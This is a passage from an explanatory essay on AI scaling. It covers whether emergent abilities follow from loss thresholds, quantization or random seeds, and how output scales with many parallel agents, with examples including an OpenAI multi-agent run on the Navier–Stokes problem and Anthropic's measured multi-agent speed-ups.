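These results tie the threshold to loss rather than model size. Under Hoffmann's formula, many combinations of parameters and data give a loss of 2.2, and a small model can reach it by training on more text. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. A very small model's loss, however, stays above 2.2 no matter how much text it trains on. The 2.2 figure is also specific to one corpus and one tokenizer, so it can't be applied to another developer's models.

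*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) gives partial support from a smaller experiment, in which small transformers had to resume an earlier sequence where it had broken off. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but most sizes learned it at about the same loss. The exception was the smallest model, which began learning one part of the task at a loss about 0.02 above the others' threshold of about 0.065. The two parts of the task also had different thresholds, so the threshold shared by Du's four tests may be specific to those tests.

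### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way in which abrupt abilities and a smooth loss curve could come from the same process. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a simple procedure, and a model either has it or doesn't. Models learn the most often needed quanta first, and the share of text that needs the k-th quantum falls as a power law:

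p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount on the text that needs it. A model with the first n quanta then has a loss above the floor only on text that needs later ones. Adding up the shares of that text gives a loss above the floor proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, so the loss above the floor is proportional to N^−α. This is the form of scaling law that Kaplan and Hoffmann fitted, although all of the improvement here comes from discrete jumps.

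A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the k-th skill is needed in a share 1/(k(k+1)) of the text (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on), and the loss is 1 where the model lacks the needed skill and 0 where it has it. The average loss once the model has learned the first n skills is then exactly 1/(n+1).

| Model | Skills learned | Average loss | Score on skill 10 | Score on skill 30 | Score on skill 50 |
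|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.1000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 19 | 0.0500 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 39 | 0.0250 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| D | 79 | 0.0125 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average loss halves from each model to the next, so a researcher can predict model D's loss from the other three. On a test of skill 50, the first three models score zero and model D gets a perfect score. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher could not predict the jump in skill 50 from the loss curve, because learning that skill lowers the average loss by only 0.0004. A test that draws on all of skills 1 to 80 and gives partial credit, however, would show steady progress.

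Michaud's team built an artificial task with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell roughly as a power law.

The pattern is less clear in real language. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud's team suggests that most tokens depend on many quanta at once. That may be true, but the loss would also improve gradually if skills themselves grew gradually, and these curves alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The quantization model is therefore also hard to refute, since any smooth curve can be treated as a sum of small jumps.

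Tests of the quantization model's exponents have given mixed results. If each quantum needs a minimum number of training examples, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), where α is the exponent for parameters. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 would then give about 0.071 for data, but Kaplan's team measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model also usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, keeps discrete skills but predicts equal exponents for parameters and steps, which is closer to published results. Researchers still use the basic picture. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives from it a scaling law for developers who are running out of new text. Repeating old text adds no new rare skills, so a larger model helps less when unique data is scarce.

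### The same size, with and without the skill

A scaling curve usually shows one trained model at each size, but two models of the same size can differ because training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment that trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes these choices. The task was to add numbers longer than those in the training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. Depending on which seeds the researchers chose, the same set of models could produce a smooth scaling curve or a sudden breakthrough.

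Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing model sizes, and that every model either has the skill or lacks it. The average over many runs rises evenly. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single jump, with only failures below it and only successes above. Another researcher may see the jump at a different size.

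The jump in each network here is real and not an artifact of the metric, but there is no threshold size at which it happens. The two groups are also the sign of a first-order transition that was missing from the grokking runs by Bi's team. Some published claims of emergence rest on single runs, which are not enough to tell a threshold in size from a smoothly rising chance of success.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, another 2025 study, is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The study trained a 3.6-million-parameter network to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and tracked the length of its words and how many were correct or incorrect. At one point in training, fragments gave way to real words, while the loss curves showed nothing unusual. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so this is again all-or-nothing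 marking. The study also used only one model size, so it cannot show any effect of scale.

### What "emergence" ought to mean

Complexity scientists have a different complaint, which is that abruptness was never the point. Krakauer and colleagues cite a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), that covers around 100 papers, and say that most of those papers equate emergence with a discontinuous rise in ability. They would reserve the word for cases where success at a task comes with a new and simpler organisation inside the network. They give five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

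- adding more parts produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description
- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, does the same
- the system uses compressed internal representations
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities
- it can use what it acquired on one task to solve others

A jump in a test score alone does not establish any of these. Krakauer and colleagues reject double descent as evidence, in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as models grow, because ordinary regression can show the same pattern. They also distinguish language models from crystals and magnets, where simple, nearly identical parts produce order that nobody put in. In a language model, training adjusts every parameter individually to fit a vast body of human writing. Much of the structure comes from that text, and the researchers think "learning" usually describes the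 result well enough.

By their standard, Nanda's network is a better candidate than GPT-3's addition scores. It replaced thousands of memorised sums with a method that uses five frequencies, and Nanda's team could account for 95 per cent of the variation in its output with that short description. The method formed gradually, but that would not count against the network.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends the wider use of the word. He argues that a network's abilities arise from many simple, nonlinear parts acting together and can't be worked out from the parts one by one, and that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss this central point. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the trained network as much as starting from entirely new random weights. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that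 large networks differ in kind from small ones. Small networks are nonlinear too, and Nanda's team worked out the behaviour of one from its weights.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence without reference to jumps. It defines emergent intelligence as the existence of a limit that performance approaches as data, model size and training steps all grow without end. On this account, scaling laws describe how fast a model approaches that limit, so emergence is compatible with smooth improvement. The paper concludes that designs like GPT-2 have such a limit and designs like GPT-1 do not. Researchers who disagree about whether language models have emergent abilities may therefore agree about every measurement and differ only in how they define emergence.

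### ARC-AGI-3 as a test case

Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 look like the jumps Wei and colleagues described. The benchmark consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the leading models when the benchmark was released in March. In July, the foundation reported 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7 per cent for Astra on its Standard harness, the software it uses to connect models to the puzzles for like-for-like comparison.

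Someone planning in March could reasonably have called the ability absent. Yet even this rise can look smooth if the score is treated as a success rate and plotted as the natural log of the odds of success. That value went from −5.3 to −0.8 in about four months and then to 0.5 in about six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. As with the addition scores, though, three points chosen afterwards prove little.

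Like the Epoch index, the series can't isolate the effect of size, whichever axis is used. The three models come from two companies and may differ in much besides size, and developers had months after the release to train for puzzles of this kind. A controlled experiment would keep the data and method fixed, as Du's team did, train several sizes with several seeds at each, and test them all with the same harness. The harness alone can change a score greatly. On the day Astra scored 62.7 per cent, the foundation also tested it with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI, and it scored 99.9 per cent.

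## The case that more agents are simply more labour

On the simplest view of a group of agents, each copy of the model is a worker, and ten copies do ten times as much work as one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this view its best-known phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described a future model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and noted that the computers used to train it could then run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies could do unrelated jobs or work together as people do.

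Copies have advantages that no human workforce has. A firm that hires a thousand engineers has to find people who have each spent many years in education. A developer pays to train a model once, and can then start a thousand equally skilled copies whenever it has the computers to run them and shut them down when the job is finished. In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that larger human populations have produced more new ideas, and that a firm of AI workers would have both a huge population and perfect transfer of knowledge between its members. The benefit of shared improvements could grow faster than the number of agents. If each of ten agents finds one improvement and all ten use every improvement, the group gets a hundred uses out of them, where a lone agent gets one.

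Amodei himself expected far less than proportional growth. He forecast that millions of AI copies would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. Experiments take time no matter how many copies are working. Knowledge also doesn't transfer automatically between copies. What an agent learns during a job stays in the text it is working with and doesn't change the parameters that all the copies share. The other copies benefit only if the agent writes the lesson down and they read it, or if the developer trains the model again.

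### Separate jobs

Output grows in proportion to the number of agents exactly when the jobs are independent. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents to translate and an agent needs ten minutes for each. One agent takes about a week, ten agents take about 17 hours, and 1,000 agents take ten minutes. The agents never need to communicate, so adding one doesn't slow the others down.

The rule stops holding once every job has its own agent, so 10,000 agents would also take ten minutes. It can stop holding earlier if the agents share something scarce. If one person spends a minute checking each translation, the checking takes 17 hours, so using more than ten agents saves the company almost no time.

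### Many attempts at one problem

In 2024, two groups of researchers reported gains from having many copies of a model separately attempt the whole of a hard problem. This is the crudest way to use many agents on a problem that isn't already divided into parts.

*More Agents Is All You Need*, by Junyou Li and colleagues at Tencent, put the same question to a model many times and took a vote on the answers. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, 15 copies of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters did about as well as one copy of the 70-billion-parameter version. The copies exchanged no messages, so despite the title they were not agents in the sense used here. Fifteen answers from the smaller model also take nearly three times as much computing as one answer of the same length from the larger.

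Voting can only bring out the answer the model already tends to give. If a question has two possible answers and each copy is independently right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 15 is right 79 per cent of the time. If each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 21 per cent of the time, and adding more copies lowers that figure further.

Bradley Brown and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), studied repeated sampling, in which a problem counts as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. Across many tasks and models, the share of problems solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew by up to four orders of magnitude.

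Extra attempts resemble added labour while success is still unlikely. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand, ten attempts give a 1 per cent chance, a hundred give 9.5 per cent and a thousand give 63 per cent, so growth is close to proportional at first and then levels off. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. The first few attempts solve the easy ones, leaving problems where p is much smaller, which is why 250 times the attempts solved only 3.5 times as many software faults.

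Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. For software faults, a program can do this by running tests. On problems without an automatic checker, Brown's team found that voting and scoring models stopped getting better at choosing answers after a few hundred samples, even when the samples included a correct one.

### Models trained to work together

The copies in the 2024 experiments never read one another's work, but OpenAI now trains its models partly in environments that contain other agents. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who was not involved in the repeated-sampling study, described this training in September 2026 interviews reported by Understanding AI. He said the company gives the models tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach objectives together.

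Newer agents choose their own structure for each task, whereas people designed the team in earlier systems. In June 2025 Brown complained in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that most multi-agent work used hand-made rules, which he did not expect to keep improving with more computing power. A slide from OpenAI's developer conference that year still showed a strict architecture with a formal hierarchy.

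Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He credits the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful, and has said little about what else OpenAI changed. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* that the company was selling teams of agents as a product by 29 September 2026.

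Brown uses groups of agents mostly to save time, since nobody wants to wait three years for a reasoning model's answer. He told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that a group uses the same kind of test-time compute in parallel, but less efficiently than one long chain of thought, because no single agent has the whole context. This claim, from someone who builds these systems, is weaker than "ten copies do the work of ten".

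### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest demonstration so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a million dollars for each solution. The official version has four statements, two that the motion stays smooth (A and B) and two that it can break down (C and D).

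According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August when it heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It then set the model to work on all those still open and a few other problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

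The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, and agents could send messages only within their own group. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D, so the company did not have to guess what the answer would be.

The first success was on an easier problem involving the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and produced a proof that a fluid obeying these equations can break down without any outside force.

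OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution had received such prompts. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

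In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks. Its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite, which establishes statements C and D. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If 10,000 agents produced all of it, each sent on average about 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they probably worked mostly alone. Patel's perfect transfer of knowledge would have taken more tokens than the research did. If every agent had read every message, at 100 tokens a message, the group would have read 2.7 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as it wrote.

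Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

Patel calculated that a person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to get through 130 billion tokens. That assumes people think at about 270 tokens a minute and that every token the agents wrote was worth thinking. Patel was surprised that the penalty for working in parallel wasn't larger, but then allowed that it might be large. Brown replied that nobody has good science on groups of this size. In a Chinese account of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*, 许 warns against treating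 the figure as a measure of research speed, since the agents duplicate work and lose information when they pass it on.

### Whether the proof holds

When OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, nobody outside the company had verified it and the Clay institute had not accepted it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University.

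Their confidence rested largely on Lean, which checks the code and not the written argument. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which finds that the two differ. The Lean version often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions may change than the corresponding results in the written argument do, as in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. A successful check of the code therefore doesn't show that the written argument is right.

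Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the published explanation still needs checking. The Lean proof matters more than the explanation for judging what 10,000 agents can do, and the mismatch between the two does little to weaken that evidence.

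A later announcement is easy to confuse with this one. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved a breakdown in a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Nobody outside their team had reported checking the proof when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* described it.

### What the run says about numbers

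The run shows that about 10,000 agents can work on one problem without falling into disorder, and that their work can produce a proof. It doesn't show that the problem needed that many, because OpenAI has no result for one agent or for 1,000 on the same problem. The Euler run is the closest to a smaller trial, but its problem was easier, and its solution then went into the larger group's prompts.

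During the four days, the model also improved, the agents received the Euler result, and OpenAI's researchers chose the target and carried ideas between groups that could not talk to each other. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. We cannot tell from the run how much the agents' own messages contributed and how much this human direction added. Peter Woit of Columbia University asked for the missing details the day after the announcement. In *A Modest Proposal* he argues that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe their methods as experimental scientists do, including the prompts, the training data and the dates.

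The problem also seemed ready to be solved. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related questions for nearly a year, with help from Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Buckmaster published drafts on three of those questions the day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had used the same broad approach, which Buckmaster said "almost nobody" else was pursuing, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Two mathematicians with AI assistance had come close to the same result, so getting near it evidently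 did not require an enormous group.

Brown's own assessment is the strongest evidence against the idea that the number of agents produced the result. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, as Understanding AI reports. He works on multi-agent systems, so he has no obvious reason to play them down, though his employer benefits if its new model gets the credit. His view fits his 2025 argument that longer thinking would have done almost nothing for a model as weak as GPT-2. A pigeon, he told Latent Space, won't get far at chess even if it thinks for a thousand years. In the formula for repeated attempts, this is the case where p is zero, so N makes no difference.

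But the 10 per cent is an opinion, and it isn't clear what the percentage measures. If the problem needed both a strong model and a great deal of work within a few days, removing either would have prevented a proof by 5 September, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Understanding AI suggests that Brown may mean a single copy would have found the proof eventually. At the average pace of the agents in the run, one copy would have needed a hundred years to write 130 billion tokens. It might have needed far fewer tokens, since it would not have repeated other agents' work, but Brown's point about waiting still applies.

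Mathematics is also a favourable case for added labour. Brown says that progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking and that results are easy to verify, whereas AI research has to wait for experiments, many of which must run one after another. Good results from 10,000 agents on a proof are therefore only weak evidence that as many agents would do well in a laboratory.

The one-agent comparison would take a century, so it isn't practical. A run with 1,000 agents for the same 88 hours is possible and would cost about $650,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, but a single run could succeed or fail by luck. The proof is also public now, so a fair repeat on the same problem would need a model with no exposure to it.

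## The case that each added agent contributes less

Ramez Naam and Toby Ord treat agents as another input with diminishing returns. In their view, output rises smoothly as a team grows, so planners can still extrapolate it, but it rises much more slowly than the number of agents. Ord focuses mainly on how much sooner a larger team finishes the same job, while Naam focuses mainly on whether a larger team solves problems that a smaller one cannot. The returns in speed may differ a great deal from the returns in problem difficulty.

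### Work that has to be done in order

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what a machine gains from extra processors, and his argument applies equally to agents. Suppose one agent needs time T for a job, and a share s of the job consists of steps that each depend on the one before. A team of N agents can divide only the rest, so it needs sT + (1 − s)T/N. Dividing T by that gives the speed-up, a formula now called Amdahl's law:

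S(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If 5 per cent of the work is serial, no team can be more than 20 times as fast as one agent.

Suppose a programming job would take one agent 100 hours, including 5 to settle the design and fit the finished pieces together. Ten agents would need 14.5 hours, a hundred just under 6, and a thousand 5.1, so the last 900 agents save only 51 minutes. This is a best case, because the calculation assumes that the other 95 hours divide perfectly and that the agents spend no time exchanging messages.

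John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the standard reply to Amdahl's law in 1988. People with more processors usually take on bigger jobs, and the serial part often grows more slowly than the rest. If the 5 hours of design is also enough for a program a hundred times as large, a hundred agents could write that program in about 100 hours. Amdahl's law therefore seriously limits how much sooner a fixed job can be finished, but it is a milder limit when the job can grow.

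AI research involves a good deal of serial work because experiments build on earlier ones. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown does not expect teams of agents to speed up this research a hundredfold any time soon, though he does not rule out a threefold speedup. If threefold were the maximum speedup, a third of the work would be serial by Amdahl's formula.

### Copies that have the same idea

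Even when work can be divided, agents can also waste effort by doing the same part twice. Economists summarise the loss with the parallel-work exponent λ, where N agents do the work of N^λ. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and describes this range as "very much in line" with economists' estimates for human teams. In that range, a hundred agents would do the work of 10 to 25.

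The total labour needed for a job rises as N^(1−λ). If one agent needs 100 hours, a hundred agents need 10 hours at λ = 0.5, or 1,000 agent-hours in all. At λ = 0.7 they need 4 hours, or 400 agent-hours. So the buyer gets the result 10 times sooner for 10 times the price in the first case, and 25 times sooner for 4 times the price in the second. OpenAI sells "ultra", the GPT-5.6 setting that coordinates several agents, partly as a way to finish complex tasks faster.

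A simple model could explain an exponent of 0.5. Suppose each of N agents chooses an approach without consulting the others, and the k-th most obvious approach attracts a share of agents proportional to 1/k². The most obvious approach then attracts 61 per cent of them. The k-th approach is likely to be tried only if N/k² is around 1 or more, so the number of approaches tried grows roughly as √N. On average, ten agents try about 4 different approaches, a hundred try 13, and ten thousand try 138. Nobody has shown that agents choose this way, but copies of one model have the same parameters, so they can be expected to favour the same ideas.

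The agents could avoid duplication by announcing what they are working on, but that takes time and tokens too. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and a message from one agent to all the others interrupts 99 of them. A team can lose effort to duplicated work or to coordination, and a good organisation keeps the total low.

If Ord's range holds for the Navier–Stokes run, its 10,000 agents were equivalent to between 100 and 630 perfectly efficient ones. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent would have needed between one and six years to get the same result, rather than the century it would take one copy to write every token the group produced. A team of 1,000 would have needed 12 to 18 days. These figures are rough at best, because they apply an estimate for one model to a stronger one and to what may be far larger teams.

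### The best of many attempts

Where agents work separately on the same problem and a checker keeps the best result, the arithmetic is harsher. Suppose the quality of an attempt follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected quality of the best of N attempts is μ + σm(N), where

m(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one attempt falls below x. The integrand is x times the chance that one of the N attempts lands at x and all the others fall below it. For large N, m(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N), more slowly than ln N.

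The table lists this rule beside the other two. The three rules measure different things, so the rows should be compared by how their values grow, not by how large they are.

| Rule | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up with 5% serial work | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Work done at λ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Work done at λ = 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 631 |
| Best attempt, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

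If attempts at writing a program average 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten scores about 68, the best of a hundred about 73, and the best of ten thousand about 79. A billion attempts would raise the best score to about 90. In this example, a better model helps more than more attempts. If a new model averages 70 points with the same standard deviation, its best of ten scores higher than the old model's best of a thousand.

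The gain also depends on the checker and on σ, which may be small when every attempt comes from the same model. If the checker's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain halves. A hundred attempts with that checker then give a smaller expected gain than ten with a perfect one.

The most important assumption in this calculation is that the value of attempts follows a bell curve. If instead a few attempts are worth far more than the rest, so that the chance of a result worth more than x falls as 1/x², the best of N grows roughly as √N, and a hundred times as many attempts give a best result worth about ten times as much. Test scores can't grow like this for long because they have a maximum, but the value of new scientific ideas might. That is a reason not to apply the best-of-N row to research without evidence about how the value of research ideas varies.

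### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, issued with the model in May, includes some of the few direct comparisons between one agent and several. The comparisons use two benchmarks. In BrowseComp, an agent searches the web for facts that are hard to find. In ProgramBench, it receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a working clone from scratch.

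In one arrangement, three or five agents worked as peers, each with the full task and the same tools. They could message one another or pause until a message arrived, and a designated lead submitted the answer. On ProgramBench, each agent had its own copy of the project and shared code through Git, a system for merging programmers' changes.

Anthropic estimated how long the runs took by dividing each agent's tokens by fixed processing rates and adding the measured running time of the tools, instead of timing the runs with a clock. This keeps busy servers from distorting the comparison, but a customer might see a different speed-up.

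On the 166 ProgramBench tasks that Anthropic used, the three-agent team reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent. It led for most of the run, but then all the scores levelled off and converged. The two extra agents helped produce a partly working clone sooner but hardly affected its final quality.

On BrowseComp, the speed-up from adding agents depended on how hard the problem was. Anthropic ranked the 1,266 problems by how often earlier Claude models had solved them. On the easiest problems, which those models always solved, five agents were no faster than one, probably because coordination used up the time they saved. On problems that the earlier models solved less than half the time, the median speed-up was about threefold. λ therefore depends on the job as well as the model, and a company that gives its agents mostly easy work should expect a value near zero.

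Averaged over all the problems, the team scored 85.4 per cent, against 84.3 per cent for one agent, in a fifth of the time. A fivefold speed-up from five agents would mean λ = 1, the proportional case. But each member of the team had to stop at a million tokens, while the lone agent could continue to ten million, so some of the time saved may be time that the lone agent spent on problems it would never have solved.

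λ follows from a speed-up S and a team size N as ln S / ln N. The same two numbers also give a serial share under Amdahl's law, and the table extends both readings to a hundred agents.

| Measurement | λ | Serial share | Speed-up of 100 agents at this λ | Speed-up of 100 agents under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, 3 agents, 1.8 times as fast | 0.54 | 33% | 12 | 2.9 |
| BrowseComp, hard problems, 5 agents, 3 times as fast | 0.68 | 17% | 23 | 5.7 |

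Both values of λ fall within Ord's range, although they come from another company's model, which modestly supports his view. The two rules in the table fit the same measurement perfectly but differ by a factor of four at a hundred agents, so measuring a single team size can't determine which is right. A researcher has to measure several sizes and see whether λ stays the same.

Anthropic tested larger teams with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to Understanding AI, performance improved most between one agent and ten, with much smaller gains beyond that. This is slower than logarithmic growth, in which going from ten agents to a hundred would help as much as going from one to ten. Yet the hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, and the smaller teams caught up only later. The extra ninety agents would therefore seem worthwhile to someone with a two-hour deadline, but not to someone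 with a free week.

Ord's exponent gives an idea of how much longer ten agents would take than a hundred. If it applied to Opus 5.5, a hundred agents would work 3 to 5 times as fast as ten, so ten would need 6 to 10 hours to match what a hundred did in two. The ten would use between a third and a half as many agent-hours.

Using multiple agents can also improve scores, not just speed. In another BrowseComp arrangement, one Opus 4.8 agent only assigned searches to other agents and waited for all of them to finish. This was slower than the team of peers but scored 88.5 per cent, the highest of any arrangement. The group slightly outscored Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, which scores 87.9 per cent on the same benchmark in a table compiled by R&D World (2026). However, the coordinating agent had no token limit, and Anthropic found that its multi-agent arrangements generally used more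 tokens.

Weak evidence also comes from Anthropic, which can run as many copies of its models as its computers allow. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures do not show AI sustaining a doubling in the pace of development. This fits steep diminishing returns, but it fits equally well with a shortage of computing power for experiments, or with a model that, by Anthropic's own assessment, still cannot replace the company's researchers.

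### Naam's argument about difficulty

Naam accepts that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents and that more agents solve many problems faster, but he has doubts about harder problems. He notes that a model's score often rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power it uses on a question. Some multi-agent results flatten even more sharply, and he concludes that the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or slower growth. He counts these among the strongest diminishing returns he has found in AI.

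He contrasts this with forecasts that assume each added agent contributes much more. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers (λ = 1). The paper by Chan and colleagues has a higher exponent, 1.38. The gap is already wide at a hundred agents, and Naam calculates that it grows to orders of magnitude at a billion.

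Naam also gives a real-world example from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Fitting a power law to these figures gives an exponent of about 0.1. But token use doesn't measure the number of agents, and the number of experiments depends on how many computers are free to run them. The experiments may also have improved, which counting them would not show.

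Naam argues that parallel agents can help automate a search through possible settings for an AI system but look far less useful for discovering new concepts. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing those problems up. He says there is less experimental data than he would like, and he plans to revise his view as more arrives.

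His extrapolation to a billion agents is the weakest part. It extends experimental curves about seven orders of magnitude past the hundred agents of his other comparison, and Anthropic's two measurements show how widely equally good fits can diverge after a much shorter extrapolation. The use of test scores is also a problem, because a team's curve has to flatten as it approaches full marks, whatever is happening to its ability. R&D World gives Claude Mythos 5 a BrowseComp score of 88.0 per cent alone and 93.3 per cent with several agents. That is a gain of only 5.3 points out of a possible 12, but it eliminated 44 per cent of the failures.

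The distinction between speed and difficulty also weakens when the work accumulates. Understanding AI points out that a team running experiments on AI does not get smarter, but can help make the next model smarter. For such research, Ord's exponent may be a better guide than Naam's curves, though its implications depend on how hard each further improvement is to find.

The blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, asks how much this matters while models keep improving so quickly. A firm that expects a much better model within months has less reason to care whether its hundredth agent is worth a tenth or a hundredth as much as its first.

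### Whether the exponent can rise

The main reply to both men is that λ describes today's agents and may not describe next year's. Human teams have had thousands of years to learn to cooperate, whereas OpenAI has only recently begun training models alongside other agents. If much of the duplicated work comes from this lack of training, more training should reduce it.

Anthropic also tried Opus 4.8 with a lead agent that could create up to four helpers at a time and keep working alongside them. On ProgramBench, this setup was faster than a single agent but slower than three peers. The lead agent setup and the three peers used the same model, so at least part of the difference in speed came from how the agents were organised.

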